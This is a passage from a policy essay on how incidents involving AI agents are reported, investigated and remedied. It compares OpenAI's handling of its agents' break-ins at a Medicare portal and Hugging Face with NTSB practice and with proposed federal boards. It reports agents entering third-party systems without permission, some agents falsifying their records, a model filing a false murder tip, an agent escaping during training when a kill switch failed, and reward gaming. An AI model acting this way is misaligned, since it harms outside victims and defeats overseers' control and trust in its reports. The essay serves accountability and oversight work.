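The Australian case took much longer. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. A minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what followed.

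OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning, the company emailed Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. It explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

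Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. The government was slow too, but most of the delay was OpenAI's. The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took about 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia.

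Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

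Kwon's explanation is plausible. Anthropic's changing diagnosis of its own incidents shows why reviewers should be slow to reach conclusions. But to protect a server, its owner needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and what it did there, not why it happened. OpenAI presumably knew at least some of this by 12 August.

The Philadelphia case had the opposite problem. During an automated test, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the nine days.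 To discover the tip sooner, Anthropic would have needed to watch its tests more closely.

### Notice without a verdict

In American air accident investigations, victims' families do not have to wait a year for the probable cause to learn what investigators have found so far, and nobody has to decide who was at fault before talking to them. The NTSB runs a service for families that is separate from its investigators' work. Under the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996, it must, as far as practicable, brief families before it briefs the public and tell them about its hearings, which they may attend. Families are not parties to the investigation and take no part in establishing the facts.

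A laboratory could copy this by giving one team the job of informing outsiders and the authority to do so before the review ends. A short message, marked as provisional, could list the affected systems, the dates, the data the agent reached, the credentials to replace and a person to call. The team should also make sure the message reaches someone who can act on it, which an email to a public inbox may not do. If OpenAI had worked this way in August, Services Australia could have started its repairs about four weeks earlier.

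The comparison is limited because the NTSB does not work for the airline, whereas this team would work for the company that caused the harm and might be tempted to play it down. Outsiders would still need some way to check what the team told them.

### Explanation, voice and remedy at Hugging Face

For several weeks, Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, explained it better than OpenAI, the company responsible. An article published on 29 July was headlined *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's technical report followed four weeks later.

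Delangue asked OpenAI to release complete records of what its agents did, so that researchers could study them without relying on the company's summary. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this when he wrote.

OpenAI had some good reasons for caution, since complete records could expose other people's credentials or attack methods that still worked. But it had shared transcripts with METR in confidence, and it could offer a victim's experts access on similar terms. The experts could then check the company's account of what happened on the victim's servers and point out errors before publication. This would resemble the right Annex 13 gives an expert from a country whose citizens died in a crash.

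Delangue's proposed remedy was also unusual. He asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to people building cybersecurity tools. This would help the whole field, but perhaps only indirectly help Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed a badly isolated test environment. If they are right, the incident looks more like one company's mistake, and the case for an industry-wide response is weaker. Hugging Face would still have a claim for its own losses.

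### When everyone knows who was responsible

Delangue could put his demands to OpenAI in public because his company is well known and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Most victims of AI systems have less influence, and knowing who is responsible may not help them much.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied what followed the harms recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. For each of the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, which had 4,743 related reports in total, they recorded who had been harmed and whether the system's developer and deployer were known. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response, and compared similar incidents with and without a response.

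The developer and the user of the system were both known in 71.5% of incidents. Yet only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official, proactive statements by a responsible party, and those five contained little technical detail about what had gone wrong. Most of the others were reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from the companies.

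A single organisation had both developed and used the system in 45% of the incidents in the database, but in only 33% of those with responses. The developer and user were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people). After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised and legislators promised new laws. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded action partly because the victims had nobody to hold responsible.

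The study supports the conclusion that a known culprit does not guarantee accountability, but it is much weaker evidence that a known culprit makes accountability less likely. With only 48 incidents, a gap as large as the one between 45% and 33% would appear by chance about one time in ten. The tags also mix companies' answers with other people's protests, so a high number may reflect public anger rather than company accountability. Richards and colleagues also acknowledge that the database depends on English-language news and a few prolific contributors.

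They also found tentative signs that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people online, but when the company had harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. Where companies did respond substantively to individual users, existing law had usually forced them to. The laboratories of 2026 have explained far more than most companies in the database did, though often to organisations that could embarrass them. Hugging Face's customers, whose data the agents also reached, have had no comparable part in the exchange.

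### Two tracks

One way to meet all four claims without losing the benefits of candour is to run two separate proceedings. A protected inquiry looks for causes and does not assign fault. A court, regulator or parliament decides who was responsible and what they must do about it, using its own evidence. Aviation already works roughly like this, with rules that limit how courts may use investigators' reports.

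The two tracks overlap in practice. The Sydney hearing was about responsibility, but Kwon also explained there why managers at OpenAI had waited to tell the Australian government, which investigators looking for causes would want to know. Neither technical report on the Hugging Face break-in examined management decisions of that kind. Kwon gave only the company's own account of its motives, but he had to give it in public, to people who could question him.

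Evidence from an inquiry can also end up in court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* identifies the group as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to change how the company develops its models. It claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating the public about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not involved in the suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, so it might receive no compensation even if the group wins.

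The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, the same number METR had published a month earlier. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, but the rule does not cover METR's work. If critics use a voluntary inquiry to sue a laboratory, the laboratory may agree to fewer questions next time.

Legal privilege can discourage disclosure. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and much of what it prepares for a lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers brought in the outside experts who helped with its investigation. This is common after a breach and may have been sensible, but it can give a company grounds to withhold the experts' analysis from the people it harmed. Sharing that analysis with an independent investigator may forfeit the privilege, so the lawyers have reason to advise against it.

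The best division is probably between records and testimony. Logs, transcripts, alerts and their dates exist before an inquiry begins, so both tracks should be able to use them. What an engineer tells investigators about her reasoning should stay in the protected inquiry, and a court that needs her evidence can question her itself. This arrangement suits AI incidents because agents leave detailed records, provided the laboratory keeps them. Hoefer notes that voluntary federal guidance published in October asks developers to preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with.

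This would give Hugging Face and Services Australia most of what they need to establish what the agents did. It would help them less with managers' decisions, because managers may have left few records of their reasons. To learn those reasons, outsiders would still depend on someone with the power to make the managers answer questions.

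## Authority to act on the findings

A single body rarely holds all six of the powers that may be needed before an incident leads to a change. These are the powers to start an inquiry, make managers answer questions, publish the findings, recommend repairs, order changes or a halt, and penalise a company that does not comply.

| Power | Internal review team | METR at OpenAI | NTSB | European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Board in Senator Markey's bill |
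|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an inquiry | Yes, under company rules | Only by invitation | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, for incidents in its remit |
| Compel evidence | Only through management | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish | If management agrees | Yes, after redaction | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes |
| Recommend | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the transport secretary must reply | Yes | Yes |
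| Order changes or a halt | Only through management | No | No | Yes | No |
| Penalise | Only through management | No | No | Yes, with fines | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the research model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. It is therefore doubtful that the Commission could have ordered OpenAI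 to stop using it.

### Why accident boards only recommend

The main argument against letting the NTSB order the repairs it thinks necessary is that it would later have to investigate its own decisions. For example, the FAA placed the helicopter route that contributed to the Washington collision. If the NTSB had approved that route, it would have had a reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

The NTSB's history supports this argument. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation and became fully independent in 1974, as Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board* recounts. Until then, its investigators were under the same Secretary of Transportation as the FAA, an agency they often had to criticise.

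A board that only recommends also doesn't have to decide whether a fix is worth its cost. A regulator usually has to justify the cost of a new rule, which the industry can challenge in court. The NTSB can say what would have prevented the accident and leave the FAA to defend the cost of requiring it. The drawback is that the FAA can fail to do so, or put it off for years.

### What happens to the NTSB's recommendations

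Federal News Network writes that the NTSB's recommendations "are generally treated as gospel". The NTSB's own figures partly support this, since it has long reported that recipients act acceptably on roughly four in five. However, a revised checklist and a redesigned aircraft count equally in that figure, and recipients tend to delay acting on the expensive recommendations.

After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began pressing for equipment that could stop a train automatically. Congress required it on many lines only in 2008, after another collision had killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. In 1996, after the TWA 800 explosion, the NTSB asked the FAA to reduce the risk of flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA adopted a general rule 12 years later. The FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations was among the causes of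 the collision in Washington.

In both of the older cases, the change came when someone with the power to order it finally did. The NTSB's recommendations work partly because the FAA can ground aircraft and Congress can pass a law. The transport secretary must also answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which makes recommendations harder to ignore quietly. Issuing recommendations rather than orders does protect an investigator's independence, but this approach depends on having a regulator to receive them. AI laboratories in the United States have no regulator like the FAA, so a board with only the NTSB's powers would be weaker than the NTSB.

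### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a board of this kind for computer security. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, after hackers reached government networks through software from SolarWinds. Herr (2024), in testimony to the Senate, lists members from the Department of Defense, the Department of Justice, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal bodies. The rest came mostly from the technology industry. All served part-time and kept their usual jobs, as DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains.

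The US Cyber Safety Review Board never reviewed the SolarWinds breach that had led to its creation. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council, called that choice controversial and wanted the board to publish its criteria for selecting incidents. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the board had skipped a case for good reasons or because the case was embarrassing.

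The board also had no power to compel evidence. The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the board, asked Congress for a limited subpoena power and expected to use it rarely. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Herr supported the idea, saying that companies may have a profit motive for protecting information (The Washington Times, 2024). Wheeler (2024), another witness, agreed and also wanted full-time members and more than five staff. Congress did not pass the proposal.

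The board's 2024 report on Microsoft shows how much it could learn from people who cooperated voluntarily. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key without evidence for it, and had corrected this only after repeated questions from the board. The board could only make recommendations, but its report apparently helped to change the company. Within weeks, Microsoft announced that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in security.

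But Microsoft chose to cooperate. Federal News Network quotes Rob Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, on whether other companies would do the same after seeing such a blunt report: "I don't know. We're going to find out." In January 2025, before they could find out, the incoming Trump administration ended the membership of all DHS advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could empty it without asking Congress.

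### What starts an inquiry today

Most of the new AI laws tell a developer when to report an incident. They do not say that anyone must then investigate it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Officials said it did not qualify |
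| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely follows California's approach | 72 hours | Law not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | OpenAI notified the EU |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | Uninstructed actions that get past an operator's controls, and near misses | None; voluntary | Would qualify |

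Because of California's threshold, a company could break into another company's servers without having to report it under the state's main AI safety law. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below a catastrophe. The provision on deception might have applied, since some of the agents had falsified their records, but only if the falsification showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

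OpenAI told the EU about the break-in, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The European Commission can choose to investigate.

OpenAI has asked California for a wider law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia, because the model did not have to defeat any security to send it.

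American federal policy changed quickly in October. Hoefer describes Anthropic's disclosure that a model had searched for a real government form when a practice copy failed to load. The model found one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. No Act of Congress with penalties backed the task force's instruction, and in December witnesses were still asking Congress to make reporting mandatory.

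On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the agencies' definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm to outsiders. The visa applications would probably count, and the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in May, two months before the attack, might too. An agent that a hacker has tricked would not count, because the agencies treat the hacker's commands as instructions.

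This is a much better threshold for learning than California's, since it includes early signs of trouble. But reporting is voluntary, and the reports go to NIST and the NSA. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices address only those who train, test or use such agents. By its count, four laboratories disclosed about 30 unauthorised episodes between July and October, and around half reached someone outside. The complaint is fair, although Mitiga has an interest in it because it sells services to potential victims. The guidance does recommend telling the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

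None of the inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in began under these rules. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI invited METR, and officials acted after reading the news. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter on 9 September asking for documents by 1 October, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). California announced its investigation the same month, and a subpoena followed. If an incident drew less attention and the victim did not notice it, there might be no outside inquiry.

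### Orders and penalties from outside

Governments can already stop some uses of AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls at the end of the month, after members of both parties had questioned their legal basis. The controls did not follow an incident inquiry, and they applied to released models, whereas the danger at OpenAI came from an unreleased model in a private test.

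The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create a clearer power, has the same gap. It would allow DHS to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems on offer to other people and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Both limits would have excluded the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI admitted responsibility two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

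State courts may be more likely to issue an order. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. California also wants an injunction, along with civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. Counting each of the 80 alleged incidents once against each defendant would give a total of $400,000, but the court could count in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more to the company than the penalties.

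Criminal penalties are harder to apply because the main federal hacking law requires a specific intent to enter a computer without permission (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). In many of the 2026 incidents, no human had asked an agent to break in. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had reason to know what an agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

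Others think that current law is enough. At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs. Courts can decide whether those people took reasonable care. His argument is persuasive about responsibility, and it does not excuse a developer because its agent went "rogue". But a court needs evidence of those decisions, and the published reports on the Hugging Face break-in contain little about them.

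### Stopping work inside the laboratory

The people who could act fastest in 2026 worked for the laboratories. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the test on 27 June. Its management stopped the research model on 25 July, and in August the company slowed or paused other work on its most advanced models while it assessed its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

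Management made all of these decisions on advice from inside the company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they did secure one internal check, the power of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to halt a model's release. That power would be valuable if a dangerous model were about to reach customers, but the July test involved no release.

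Anthropic's pauses were similar. Its post of 31 August describes what it stopped after its own incidents and what it required before restarting:

| What Anthropic paused | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|
| Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Asked partners to commit to new practices, such as checking that a test is sealed and that its task has a solution |
| Its own cybersecurity tests, briefly | Added a monitor that blocks escape attempts, and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation |
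| Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks | Added a similar monitor; some tasks stayed paused until staff could review them or improve the monitor |

Anthropic had also used this power before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them as faulty and restored each of those only after fixing it. No government had demanded these costly decisions, and they are good evidence that a laboratory will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But they did not prevent the summer's incidents, partly because, as Anthropic admits, it had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

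Outsiders scrutinised the repairs much less than the incidents. Anthropic resumed most of the work on its own judgement while METR's review was still only a plan. In October, METR and Redwood ran an exercise against OpenAI's monitoring, which is the kind of check a repair needs, but OpenAI had already begun to restart work.

Managers may have full authority to stop a training run but lack a working way to do it. According to California's complaint, which no court has tested, an agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Tom's Hardware reports that a "kill switch" failed and that OpenAI then paused training again.

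Under the federal practices described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should confirm that shutdown mechanisms, monitors and logs are working before they restart an agent. The practices also recommend outside auditors, but they leave the decision to restart with senior leadership, who need only be satisfied with the level of risk, as OpenAI's managers may well have been on 7 July.

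### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief asks governments to do seven things:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace an agent reliably to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
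6. Try out safe harbours that reward early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan their repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have alerted a government to the warnings of May and June 2026 before the attack, if OpenAI had recognised them as near misses. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which spent several days fighting an intruder it could not identify. The last is the most neglected in practice. Google's engineers learned that people don't finish repairs unless someone tracks them, and the same is probably true of a laboratory under pressure to release its next model.

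The seven fit together reasonably well, but the third raises the question of who would investigate. Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Several members of Congress have proposed something close to this.

### Senator Markey's board

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate would confirm for five-year terms. At most three could belong to the same party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It could also investigate near misses and failures of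 government oversight. Like the NTSB, it would not assign fault or liability.

The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. This design would fix most of the problems with METR's position at OpenAI. The board could choose its own questions, interview the managers who resumed the test, and publish the answers without the company's permission.

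The board's remit might still not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Johnson describes it as covering attacks on federal information systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov describes a broader remit that focuses mainly on critical infrastructure. A website that hosts AI models might not qualify under the narrower version. Congress could settle the question by letting the board review any case in which an AI agent enters a third party's system.

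A Republican and a Democrat introduced a rival bill in the House on 18 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, it would place a similar board inside CISA, with written criteria for choosing incidents and a majority vote to open each review. Neither proposed board could order a repair. The criteria address DFRLab's complaint about SolarWinds, but placing the board in CISA is less promising because CISA is part of DHS, which dismissed the last board.

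Congress could grant the missing powers separately. Three House members have published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks or face civil penalties. If a regulator enforced that law and a separate board investigated incidents, the two would resemble the FAA and the NTSB. All of these were still proposals in early December.

### Cost, secrecy, politics and fear

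A board could not fully investigate every incident. The NTSB needed a year for one collision, the laboratories disclosed about 30 episodes in four months, and qualified investigators are scarce. These limits are a good reason to reserve full inquiries for the most serious cases and for near misses that show something new, and to let the board rely on a laboratory's own experiments when the board can repeat them. They are a weaker reason not to have a board at all. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, warned at the December hearing that a rule may take two or three years to write, by which time the technology will have changed. That problem would affect a board less than a detailed technical rule, because a board investigates whatever happens next.

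Laboratories will worry, with some justification, about keeping secrets. A subpoena could expose very valuable training methods or an attack that still works, and the board's own computers would become a target. But investigators can read material without publishing it. More importantly, the board, not the laboratory, would decide what to leave out. If incident reports go mainly to the NSA and defence officials, they may never reach the public. Wheeler wanted the Cyber Safety Review Board to work only with unclassified material, which would be a sensible rule here too.

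Political control is the most serious of the four objections. The president would choose the members of Markey's board, and MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Fixed terms and a limit on party membership help, but they may not stop a determined president. In May 2025, the White House removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The NTSB still had other members, a permanent staff and a budget from Congress, and it finished its work on the Washington collision and bluntly criticised a federal agency. The Cyber Safety Review Board had few staff and was not established by law, so when its members left, the inquiry ended. An AI board would need to be able to keep working after losing a member.

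The last objection is that companies will report less to a body that can question them. This is probably true of voluntary reports, and Markey's anonymous system for near misses may not reassure a laboratory that could be identified from the details of its tests. For serious incidents, a duty to report would make the board less dependent on companies' goodwill, and a subpoena would help it find what a company left out. Denmark's aviation law required reports and protected the people who made them, and reporting rose.

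GovAI's safe harbours could offer a company something similar, such as a smaller penalty for an early and complete report. They should not reduce what the company owes those it harmed. Otherwise, Hugging Face could lose its right to compensation because OpenAI had been candid with a regulator.
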